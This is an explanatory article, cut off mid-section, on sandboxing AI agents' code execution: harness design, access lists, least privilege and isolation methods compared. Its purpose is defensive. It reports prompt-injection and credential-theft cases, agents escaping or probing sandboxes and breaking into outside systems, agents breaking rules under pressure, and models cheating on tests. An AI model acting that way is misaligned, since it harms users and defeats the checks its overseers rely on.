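# Sandboxed tool use in AI models: limiting what a model can execute and checking what it says it ran

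## What happens when a model runs code

Sandboxed tool use means letting an AI model run programs inside an environment that restricts what those programs can reach. On its own, a language model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. Developers give it such abilities through an ordinary program called a *harness*, which reads the model's output, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The code usually runs in a *sandbox*, which limits the files, network destinations and system functions it can use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell hosted versions of this arrangement, and coding assistants on people's own computers work in much the same way.

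Anyone who sets limits on such a system has to know which machine carries out each step, because a limit works only on the machine where the action happens. To check a claim like "I ran the script and it returned 42", a reader also needs to know where the script would have run.

### From a request to a result

A *tool call* is a structured request in the model's output that the harness may carry out. A *tool result* is the text the harness then returns to the model. An *agent* is a model and a harness running in a loop of calls and results until a task ends.

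Suppose a user asks for the SHA-256 hash of a file called `note.txt`, which contains only the letters "abc". SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. In this example, the harness runs on the developer's server, the model runs on its provider's servers, and the code runs in a sandbox on another machine.

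| Step | Machine | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's server | The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of one tool, which runs shell commands |
| 2 | Provider's servers | The model produces a tool call containing the command `sha256sum note.txt` |
| 3 | Developer's server | The harness parses the call, checks it against its rules and passes the command to the sandbox |
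| 4 | Sandbox | A program reads the three bytes, prints `ba7816bf…f20015ad` and exits with code 0, meaning success |
| 5 | Developer's server | The harness wraps the printed text in a tool result and sends it to the model with the conversation so far |
| 6 | Provider's servers | The model produces a sentence giving the hash |
| 7 | Developer's server | The harness finds no further tool call, shows the sentence to the user and stops |

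Only step 4 computes a hash. The model runs twice, in steps 2 and 6, and the second time it copies the digits from its input.

Commercial interfaces follow this pattern. OpenAI's shell tool uses a pair of items named `shell_call` and `shell_call_output`. The call holds a list of commands and can include a time limit and a maximum output length. The result holds what the program printed, its error messages, and either an exit code or a note that time ran out. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation describes the same pairing for its Claude models, with an identifier that ties each result to its call. Any time limit in the model's call is only a suggestion. OpenAI tells developers who run the commands themselves to enforce their own limit, inspect each command before it runs, and log the outcome.

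Step 3 is the point of control, where the harness can run the command, refuse it, hold it until a person approves, or do nothing. OpenAI's sample code includes a placeholder that accepts any command, runs none, and returns the text "Shell is not available. Needs to be implemented first." with an exit code that signals failure. The sample's instructions tell the model that it can execute shell commands. If a careless developer had made the placeholder return a plausible version number instead, the model would have received it as an ordinary tool result, with nothing in the message to mark it as false.

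The model gets only the information about a run that the harness returns, which can leave gaps even when everything works. When Claude saves a file in Anthropic's hosted tool, the application receives a list of the captured files but Claude does not. Anthropic therefore suggests prompting Claude to list the output folder in the same command, so that the printed listing confirms the capture.

With a hosted tool, the provider also takes over steps 3 to 5. Anthropic's servers run every command and normally return the results within the same request, so the developer sees one request and one response even if the model ran several times in between. *How Gemini Managed Agents Works under the Hood* (Schmid, 2026) describes how a single call to Google's agent service similarly boots a sandbox, where the model repeatedly picks tools, runs code and reads output until the task is done. An application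 that combines a hosted tool with its own code tool has two machines with separate files. Anthropic warns that Claude can use the wrong machine, or proceed as if a file saved on one existed on the other.

The harness can also sit inside the sandbox. *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic first built Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, with the whole loop inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own *kernel*, the core of an operating system that controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, and no agent was running to explain the error. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It judged that the change reduced security only slightly, since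 the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on the code.

### The same request without a tool

If the model gets the same question without the tool, no program reads `note.txt`. The model can still produce 64 hexadecimal digits in the right format, because it has learned what such output looks like.

The digits may be right if the user pasted the file's contents into the request, because a capable model can try to work through the algorithm in text. For a file this small, that takes 64 rounds of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and an error in any round makes the hash wrong. The hash of "abc" is also a published test value for SHA-256, so a model may reproduce it from its training data. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ran any code. If the file's contents are not in the input, the digits are made up.

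In the best-known demonstration of simulated output, from ChatGPT's first week, Jonas Degrave prompted the model to act as a Linux shell and reply only with what the terminal would show. Willison (2022), a programmer who writes about language models, linked to the experiment on 5 December 2022. ChatGPT printed a working directory, appeared to create a file and later displayed its contents, and correctly listed the first ten prime numbers. It also returned what Willison called hallucinated replies to network requests, including some from an imagined version of itself. The output was realistic enough that some readers suspected it came from a real machine.

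ChatGPT had no machine on which to run the commands. The file seemed to persist because the earlier commands were still in the model's input. The timing also suggests that the run was simulated, since the prime-number program took about 30 seconds on Degrave's computer and ChatGPT answered in about 10. The time a simulated run takes depends on the length of the reply, and hardly at all on how much work the program would have done.

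Current models asked to act as a terminal without a tool still predict the output, though their predictions are better. Developers can now attach a real interpreter, which the model can call when a question needs one. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, for data analysis and simulation, and when a user explicitly asks it to run something. It answers simple arithmetic, well-known mathematical facts and easy unit conversions directly. So even with a tool attached, some figures in an answer don't come from running code, but users can ask for a run if they want one. Developers using OpenAI's interface can require a tool call by setting the tool choice to "required". A later section covers how to detect when a model falsely claims to have run something.

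### How output reaches the outside world

As the trace shows, a model affects the world outside its environment only through a program that acts on its output. All the controls in this field rest on this limit. (People who read the output can also act on it, but no sandbox covers them.) You can find out what a model could do by listing the programs that act on its output and establishing what each of them can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code in a sandbox can use whatever files, credentials and network are available to its environment. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a service.

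Some tools run outside the sandbox. A developer can add a remote tool that OpenAI's own service connects to, and turning off the sandbox's network does not block that connection.

The access can exist because someone granted it, left it open by mistake, or gained it through a flaw.

Nearly all ordinary use of an agent relies on access it has been granted, such as a connected mailbox from which it sends mail. That access can also do harm, as a case from Cowork shows. The product had an *allowlist*, which permitted listed destinations and blocked all others. Anthropic's own service was on the list because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside party then reported an attack by *prompt injection*, text placed in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and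 Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The allowlist did not block the upload because the destination was on it. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations and now regards each entry as granting access to everything reachable through that domain.

An agent can have access that nobody decided to give it, because nobody restricted it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that read like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instruction came from the user, the task as presented gave no reason for suspicion. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping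 the credentials folder out of reach. Claude had been left with access to both the outside network and the folder, although it needed neither.

A flaw is a defect in a program that enforces the boundary, such as the kernel, the sandbox software or the harness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, settings stored in a project folder took effect before the user had agreed to trust that folder. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying the reading of such settings until after the user consents. An attacker could exploit these vulnerabilities without the model's help, but Anthropic has also seen Claude itself escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic mentions this only briefly and doesn't explain how it happened, so Claude may have used a flaw or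 an opening that someone had forgotten to close.

These categories sometimes overlap. Anthropic meant to allow traffic to its own service but not uploads to strangers' accounts, so the Cowork case could equally count as access left open. A workable test is whether someone wrote the permission down, and the answer affects the repair. In the Cowork case the sandbox worked as designed, so hardening it would have changed nothing. Anthropic had to narrow the permission, and now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. A flaw needs a patch instead, and an accidental opening needs an inventory of everything the agent can reach.

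### Work between messages

A model computes only while it processes an input. After producing its last piece of output, it stops until a harness sends it something new. A chat model that promises to keep working overnight and report in the morning can do so only if a program calls it again, on a timer or in response to an event.

Other parts of the system can keep running. OpenAI lets developers run services inside its hosted shell containers, so a program started by one tool call can outlast that call. A *container* is a group of processes with its own view of files and network that normally shares the host machine's kernel, though providers use the word loosely. For its newer agent sandboxes, OpenAI warns that closing the event stream, the connection over which an application watches the work, does not cancel the task, so the agent may still be working after a user closes the window. Deleting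 the session requests a cleanup, but the request can fail while setup or execution is finishing, and the application must then retry it.

Anthropic's service can pause a long turn, which resumes only when the application sends the response back. If the application leaves out the container's identifier, the work resumes in a new container without the earlier files. Services also suspend idle sandboxes. Anthropic saves a container's state after about five minutes without activity. According to the software developer Schmalbach, Google snapshots and stops its managed agents' environments after 15 minutes.

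### What the hosted tools allow

The providers publish some of the limits on their hosted tools, and the table lists these as documented in early December 2026. It covers two Google products and OpenAI's shell tool, agent sandboxes, and Python tool, the last of which is described in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*. Google's *Code execution* describes the tool built into the Gemini API, which developers use to access Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a separate sandbox that works with any model. Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting* gives that sandbox's time limit, and its *Code Execution quickstart* gives a sample machine size.

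| Tool | Network | Memory | Run time | Storage | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code execution | None | 5 GiB, 1 CPU | 90 seconds per Python cell in code that can call other tools; limit for a whole call not stated | 5 GiB | 30 days from creation |
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | Off by default; allowlist possible | 1 GB by default; 4, 16 or 64 GB on request | Not stated | Size not stated | 20 minutes without use, then all data lost |
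| OpenAI, hosted shell | Off by default; allowlist possible | 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB | Not stated | Temporary; size not stated | Set by the developer; 20 idle minutes in the examples |
| OpenAI, agent sandboxes | On by default; can be off or limited to 1–100 named hosts | 1, 4 (default) or 16 GB | Not stated | Size not stated | May end after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
| Google, Gemini API | Not stated | Not stated | 30 seconds | Input files must fit the model's token window | Not stated |
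| Google Cloud, Code Execution | None | Configurable, for example 4 GiB with 4 virtual CPUs | 300 seconds | Files up to 100 MB per request or response | Up to 14 days, configurable |

The network column deserves the closest reading because defaults differ even between one company's products. OpenAI's Code Interpreter and shell start with network access off, while its agent sandboxes start with it on. Google's managed agents, which are not in the table, run in a full Linux sandbox, and their default depends on the platform. On Google Cloud, the network stays off until the developer declares an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Through the Gemini API, outbound access is unrestricted by default, according to Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents*. A developer who moves an agent between these products without specifying a network setting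 can easily leave access open by mistake. Setting the policy explicitly every time avoids this.

Sandbox lifetimes range from 20 minutes of inactivity to 30 days. A long-lived sandbox saves the agent from repeating its setup, but anything harmful written to its files is still there when the next task begins. OpenAI advises developers to treat Code Interpreter containers as temporary and to store their data elsewhere.

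The run-time figures help in judging claims as well as planning work. The Gemini API's environment stops after 30 seconds, so a single call to its tool cannot have performed an hour-long simulation, even if the model regenerated its code the maximum of five times after errors. Where the table lists a limit as "not stated", a developer who depends on it has to measure it or, in a self-run sandbox, set it.

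## Deciding what the model may reach

The first step, before anyone chooses a sandbox, is to write a list of the files, network destinations, accounts and tools the agent has to use, and what it has to do with each. Without this list, the defaults of whichever product the developer picks become the policy. Testers can also compare the finished sandbox with the list.

### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of running an agent by their source. The first is user misuse, in which the user directs the agent to do something harmful through malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command the user doesn't understand. The second is model misbehavior, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is outside attackers, who use prompt injection or attack the software around the model. In Anthropic's experience, better models make fewer mistakes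 but can still misbehave, because they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

A limit on the environment caps the damage from all of these sources, because it does not depend on why the agent acts. If a password never enters the sandbox, no code there can leak it, whether the idea came from the user, the model or an attacker.

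Training and instructions change how often harm happens, but not how much damage the model could do. In preliminary experiments on a hacking benchmark, OpenAI found that the harness and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate at which models compromised out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. But even a low rate of harm is a risk when an attacker can keep trying. In one test, prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them to the model's responses.

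*Blast radius* is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release. You can estimate the blast radius for a particular job by going through the list and assuming the agent does the worst thing each entry allows.

### Least privilege and confinement

The rule for writing such a list is *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies even to programs that nobody distrusts.

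For agents, the rule has to cover more than the choice of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies it to whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. For example, permission to "use email" doesn't specify whom the agent may write to or how much of the mailbox it may read.

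Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered the narrower question of how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes the data to nobody else. He called this the *confinement problem*. A cautious customer, he wrote, gives the program access only to what it needs as input or output. Even then the program may leak what it has read, and a leak, unlike an incorrect result, generally leaves no evidence. His examples of leaks include a file that the program's owner collects later, and a bill whose amount encodes a few bits of the customer's data.

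The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program, but Lampson called this "quite impractical". He proposed instead that any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. An agent's access list therefore has to include everything its tools can reach, even when the sandbox itself has no network access.

Lampson also accepted that some programs that work unconfined will not work under confinement. The list should record any useful work the limits prevent.

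### A worked access list

Suppose an office worker wants an agent to analyze a folder of sales spreadsheets and draft an email to a manager with the results.

| Need | Smallest sufficient access | What the agent loses | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the figures | Read-only access to that folder | Correcting the originals; opening files elsewhere that the spreadsheets link to | It reads everything in the folder, including a salary sheet that someone left there |
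| Calculate and draw charts | A code interpreter with its libraries already installed, no network, and caps on time and memory | Installing a library that turns out to be missing | Wrong figures, or a run that hits its caps and produces nothing |
| Save charts and working files | One empty folder, which the harness deletes after the run | Reusing earlier work | Loss of the working files |
| Address the email | One address, which the user types and the harness fixes | Looking up colleagues or copying them in | The user mistypes the address and the results go to a stranger |
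| Write the email | A tool that saves one draft and can neither read mail nor send it | Checking earlier correspondence; sending the message itself | The draft contains false or confidential figures and the user sends it without noticing |

The user can limit the worst outcome in the first row by copying only the relevant spreadsheets into a new folder. If the agent must correct the originals, Anthropic's Cowork offers a mode that allows writing but not deletion, though the agent can still ruin a file's contents by writing to it. Some mail services combine drafting and sending in a single permission. With those, the agent can save the text as a file for the user to paste into a message, so it needs no access to the mailbox.

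The rows also have to be read together, because access that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. This agent can read confidential figures, but they can leave only in a draft that a person sees first. If someone adds a web search tool so that the agent can look up exchange rates, hidden text in a spreadsheet could instruct the model to put the figures into a search query. Saving the exchange rates in the folder beforehand would be safer.

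When it is less obvious which tools a task needs, trial runs on copies of the data can help. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had several agents attempt each task, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. Human reviewers checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% had become impossible. These shared tools are only a minimum. If one run opens a file with a spreadsheet library and another uses a converter, neither tool appears in both runs, yet the agent needs one of them. *PRISM* (2026) describes a more direct test, withdrawing tools to see whether the agent can still finish.

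Developers should remove tools the job doesn't need, since asking the agent to avoid them is unreliable. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. Temporary faults, such as connection errors, made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but in another 35 it turned to one after trying two narrow tools. Prompts telling models to prefer narrow tools were of only limited help once faults occurred.

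### When the limits do not fit the task

A list of what the model may reach can also be too short. In May 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. Its sandbox blocked the internet, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent looked for a solution at length, then tried and failed to get online through the internal server that supplied its software packages.

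Something similar happened on a much larger scale that July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Agents set up an unauthorized message board, and many went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (the section on network access covers the incident). No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

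A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the figures don't establish its cause. An agent with an unsolved task may run for longer and have more time to come across the board, even if it is no more inclined to look for a way out. The comparison by reasoning effort has the same problem. OpenAI, not the agents, set the effort levels, but agents working at higher effort also had more opportunity to come across the board.

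A task can also be unsolved without being impossible. The benchmark's paper, *ExploitGym* (2026), notes that some failures may come from vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate by its authors that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the share no model has solved, perhaps because models solved some of these targets by another route. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that impossible tasks did lead agents to explore. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran one unusually persistent internal model, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of probing, so other models may do it much less.

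An experiment gives firmer evidence on one possible cause, the pressure to finish. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required approval. Each model did every task with and without pressure, which consisted of instructions to see the job through and a message that sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. The pressure raised the share of runs with violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. The tasks were otherwise the same, so the pressure caused the increase.

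Few of these agents broke a rule because they had missed it. In the runs with pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the agent had received the text of the rule. A rule in a staff handbook is therefore a weak limit on an agent. Stating the rule in the task works better, and a payment tool that refuses to pay without the required approval enforces the rule regardless of what the model does.

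Whoever sets the limits should check that the task can be done within them. The surest way is to have a person do the task once with exactly the agent's access. For the spreadsheet job, that means opening the files inside the sandbox and looking for links to anything outside the folder. Asking the agent whether the task is possible is a poor substitute. Cheng and colleagues removed a necessary tool and told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The best model, GPT-5.5, still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and the worst went ahead with 73.9%.

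Some tasks contain obstacles that appear only after the agent has begun work, such as a file that looks usable but isn't. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) calls these tasks traps. The right response is to stop and name the obstacle, and the agent needs a way to do that, which can be as simple as a form field. In *CURA* (2026), a planning model enters its reason for suspecting that a task is infeasible in a field, and a second model confirms the suspicion only if the attempt fails.

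Letting a model stop and flag a task for a human can greatly reduce cheating, though not for every model. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass them. When models had the option to flag the task, GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

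Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the test files nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, although they could still write code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. Read-only access suits this job better because a programmer needs to see the tests but doesn't need to change them.

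The exit works only if the harness treats the report as a valid end to the run. A harness that automatically prompts the agent to continue would recreate the pressure in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The report should go to someone authorized to widen the agent's access or withdraw the task.

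## Choosing how to isolate the code

An access list needs a component that enforces it, and sandboxes differ mainly in where they put that component. A program cannot read a disk directly, so to open a file it makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the user running the program may read the file, and returns a *file descriptor*, a number that the program uses for all later reads. Every kind of isolation changes some part of this process.

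Suppose an agent has written a script that opens two files on a developer's computer. The job needs one of them, `note.txt` in the project folder, but not the other, a cloud access key elsewhere in the developer's home folder. Without a sandbox, the script can open both, because it runs under the developer's account and the kernel checks only what the developer may read.

### Operating-system rules on a process

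The lightest approach runs the script as a normal process but gives the kernel extra rules for it. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt system takes a profile when the process starts, and the kernel checks each attempt to open a file against both that profile and the usual permissions. On Linux, a process can use Landlock to permanently give up access to everything outside a list of folders. Another Linux tool, bubblewrap, builds a private view of the file tree before the script starts, with some folders read-only and others missing. If the key's folder is missing, trying to open the key fails as though the file did not exist.

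seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls, is cruder. It can refuse one kind of call altogether, but it cannot tell `note.txt` from the key, because the call carries only the memory address of the path and the filter cannot look there. Sandboxes use it to remove calls the job never needs and leave the choice of files to other mechanisms.

In all of these, the host's kernel makes the decision, so an attacker needs a flaw in that kernel or a gap in the rules. Gaps are easy to leave. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read the whole computer by default, except certain denied folders. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes a similar default for Codex, which can read files almost anywhere. With either product, the script may well be able to open the key until the developer denies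 access to the key's folder.

This approach doesn't require booting a machine or building an image. Anthropic says the overhead is minimal, with some file operations slightly slower, but gives no measurement. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Docker and the file-watching tool Watchman do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks a feature that bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds a rule. The Linux sandbox can also fail inside a container whose settings block the calls it depends on. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends relying on the container for isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox.

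### Containers

A container uses some of the same kernel features and adds its own complete file tree, usually built from an image that holds the programs and libraries the job needs. A program called a container runtime, most often runc, sets this up and starts the script. When the script opens `note.txt`, the host's kernel looks in the container's tree and finds the file only if someone has mounted the project folder there. An attempt to open the key fails because the key is not in the tree.

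The host's kernel still controls what the code can access, based on the configuration the runtime set up. An attacker can look for a flaw in the kernel or a mistake in the configuration. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that run on clusters of containers, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. A careless setting can allow an escape even without a kernel vulnerability. According to Anthropic, a sandbox that can reach the Docker service's control socket effectively has access to the host.

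A container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so code runs at close to normal speed once the container has started. Most of the work is in preparing the image, because it has to contain every tool the agent will use.

### A kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. It intercepts the script's system calls and handles them itself, so the host's kernel never receives the script's own request to open a file.

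The Sentry gets access to the container's files through a companion process called the gofer, which owns them. In the original design, the Sentry sent the gofer a message for every file operation. In the newer design, now the default, the gofer sends the Sentry a file descriptor for each mounted folder. The Sentry then opens files directly from those descriptors, according to gVisor's documentation. The Sentry's own file tree is empty, so it contains no path to the key.

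An attacker has to take over the Sentry first, then break out of a process limited to a short list of system calls. gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) acknowledges that the newer scheme relies slightly less on the system-call filter and more on Linux's own file isolation, but a test that repeatedly looked up a file's details ran more than twice as fast with it.

Intercepting system calls also adds overhead. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured gVisor's performance on file opens, start-up, memory use and system calls in 2019. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 finding that system calls ran 2 to 11 times slower than normal, depending on the call and the method of interception. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced a much faster method that works without virtualization hardware, so the 2019 range probably overstates today's slowdown.

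The slowdown also depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added overhead for reading and writing memory that has already been allocated, so a long calculation should run at nearly full speed. Google Cloud lists Python and Node.js programs with many imports as harder cases, along with software builds, which open many source files.

Benchmarks may not carry over from one machine to another, so developers should time the job they actually plan to run. The forum post *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* reports that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container on a disk test. An extra layer of checks is unlikely to speed up a disk, so the test was probably measuring something other than disk speed, such as access to cached data.

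Some software fails under gVisor because the Sentry does not copy Linux exactly. In work on software-engineering tasks, gVisor's developers list possible causes: system calls that behave differently, missing system-information files, file-system differences, and timing bugs that slower system calls expose. Running a project's tests in both gVisor and an ordinary container shows which failures come from the sandbox.

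### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the script its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A *microVM*, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices, built to start quickly. When the script opens a file on the virtual disk, only the guest kernel checks whether to allow it, and the host receives only requests for blocks of data. The key is not on that disk. If the developer shares the project folder, the guest kernel forwards the request for `note.txt` to a program on the host that serves files only from that folder.

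An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine and can access whatever the developer shared with it. To reach the rest of the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the virtual machine monitor (the host program that simulates the devices) or in the host's support for virtualization. A full virtual machine simulates more hardware than a microVM. It can run a complete desktop, but it usually boots more slowly and has more device code to attack.

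A virtual machine has to boot its own kernel and needs memory set aside for it. Published start-up times for agent sandboxes are scarce. Neither of the two studies described below measured them, and Podala Narasimha reports no overheads, though he describes pools of sandboxes that start in advance to hide the delay. Anthropic's comparison of its own products gives no times, but lists low latency for operating-system rules, "container spin-up" for gVisor and a full boot for the virtual machine. For an agent that runs hundreds of two-second scripts, start-up time is the figure to measure before choosing.

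### Language runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format. The runtime that checks and executes it is an ordinary program on the host. The code can use only its own block of memory and has no instruction for system calls, so it has to use functions that the runtime supplies. To open `note.txt`, it calls one of these functions to request a file inside a folder that the developer made available beforehand, and the runtime makes the system call. If the developer made only the project folder available, the code cannot refer to the key.

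Here the runtime decides what the code can access. A flaw in the runtime, or in how it translates the code into machine instructions, would give an attacker all the access that the runtime's process has. This is a reason to restrict that process with operating-system rules as well.

A WebAssembly runtime doesn't need to boot a system, but every program and library must be available as WebAssembly. That rules out much of what a coding agent normally does, such as installing ordinary packages and starting other programs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 agent sandboxes, of which only two rely on a language runtime, and one of those also uses a container.

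### Five sandbox products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products on a single Linux server, each with its default settings. It assumes that one operator is running untrusted code on its own machines. The products use different *engines*, the software that isolates the code.

To measure how much of the host each engine used, they counted the kinds of system call that reached the host while a script loaded two common data-analysis libraries. Inside each sandbox, they tested whether code could reach 14 functions with a history of security flaws, and ran 28 checks to see whether it could learn facts about the host. They also searched public records for flaws in the engines over the 24 months to May 2026.

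| Product (engine) | Type | Kinds of host system call | Risky functions reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Published engine flaws (escapes) | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Self-hosted: unchanged for 399 days; hosted: not public |
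| Microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

An escape here means a flaw that could let code reach the host, including some for which nobody has published a complete attack.

As expected from their designs, the microVMs had the lowest system-call counts and the container had the highest. Leaks follow roughly the same order. Daytona revealed ten facts about the host, including its disks' serial numbers, which permanently identify the machine. Such leaks don't give an attacker control, but they help the attacker choose an attack.

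The column on risky functions is a poor basis for comparing a microVM with a container, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov use it to rank all five products. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but an attacker gains much less from the functions in Microsandbox. Most of those belong to the guest kernel, so exploiting one leaves the attacker inside the virtual machine, whereas in Daytona they belong to the host.

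The 11 engine flaws are few compared with the roughly 3,500 in the Linux kernel over the same period. Code in a container can try to exploit any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. In a microVM, the same code can normally use these flaws only against the guest kernel, and gVisor keeps most of them out of reach. libkrun's count of zero may only mean that its flaws are undiscovered, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public program of *fuzzing* (automated testing with malformed inputs) for it and no academic study.

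Whether a sandbox had the latest security fixes depended far more on the product than on the engine it used. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. gVisor's developers had released the fixes for its four most recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public, so anyone who updated regularly already had them. But Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. E2B's self-hosted version had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a flaw that might let code escape the sandbox. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five products, was up to date.

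Andronchik and Lokhmakov assessed products on four practical questions, covering escapes, leaks, patching and whether an operator can add further protections. No product met their standard on all four, and only gVisor met it without reservations on escapes.

These results are better evidence about the five products than about the types of isolation they use. The study covers only one container product, Daytona, which runs its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several of Linux's protections. A carefully configured container would do better. According to Prasakis, Daytona has also moved its code into private repositories since June 2026, so the study's results for it may already be out of date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov carried out no attacks and did not consider attacks between customers who share a machine. A company that sells code execution to the public needs evidence about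 such attacks from elsewhere.

### SideKernel and the cost to users

Even strong isolation only helps if people turn it on. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, a microVM for running coding agents on a Mac. Of the 68 who used coding agents, only 26 currently ran them in a sandbox, and 35 never had. Of those 35, 60% said they had never considered it.

In this small group of 33 current and former sandbox users, compatibility problems were a more common complaint than speed. Eight complained that they had to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with network connections and ports, and seven had difficulty sharing files. Only four said that the sandbox was slow.

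SideKernel uses Apple's virtualization software and a stripped-down Linux kernel. It shares the folder the user starts it from, so `note.txt` opens as usual, but the key is absent. The agent can use a command to request a file from elsewhere, and SideKernel copies it in after the user approves on the Mac. The shared folder is writable, and Prasakis accepts that an agent could destroy anything in it. He also chose to open network ports to the Mac automatically, which is convenient but would let a malicious agent offer services there.

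Prasakis then checked SideKernel and four similar products for 23 features drawn from the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes had 19 each, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru had 12 each. None of the five notified a program inside the sandbox when someone edited a shared file on the Mac. A tool that rebuilds a project whenever a file changes may therefore miss the developer's edits.

The scores are weak evidence of which product is best. Prasakis built one of the products, wrote the tests and did the scoring, although he fixed the criteria in advance. Each test records whether a feature exists, however awkward it is to use, and all tests count equally. A third of the agent users in the survey worked in cybersecurity, so sandbox use among developers generally is probably lower than the 38% he found. SideKernel's security is unproven, because the case for it rests on the general design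 of microVMs and nobody has formally reviewed the code.

### Three products as worked choices

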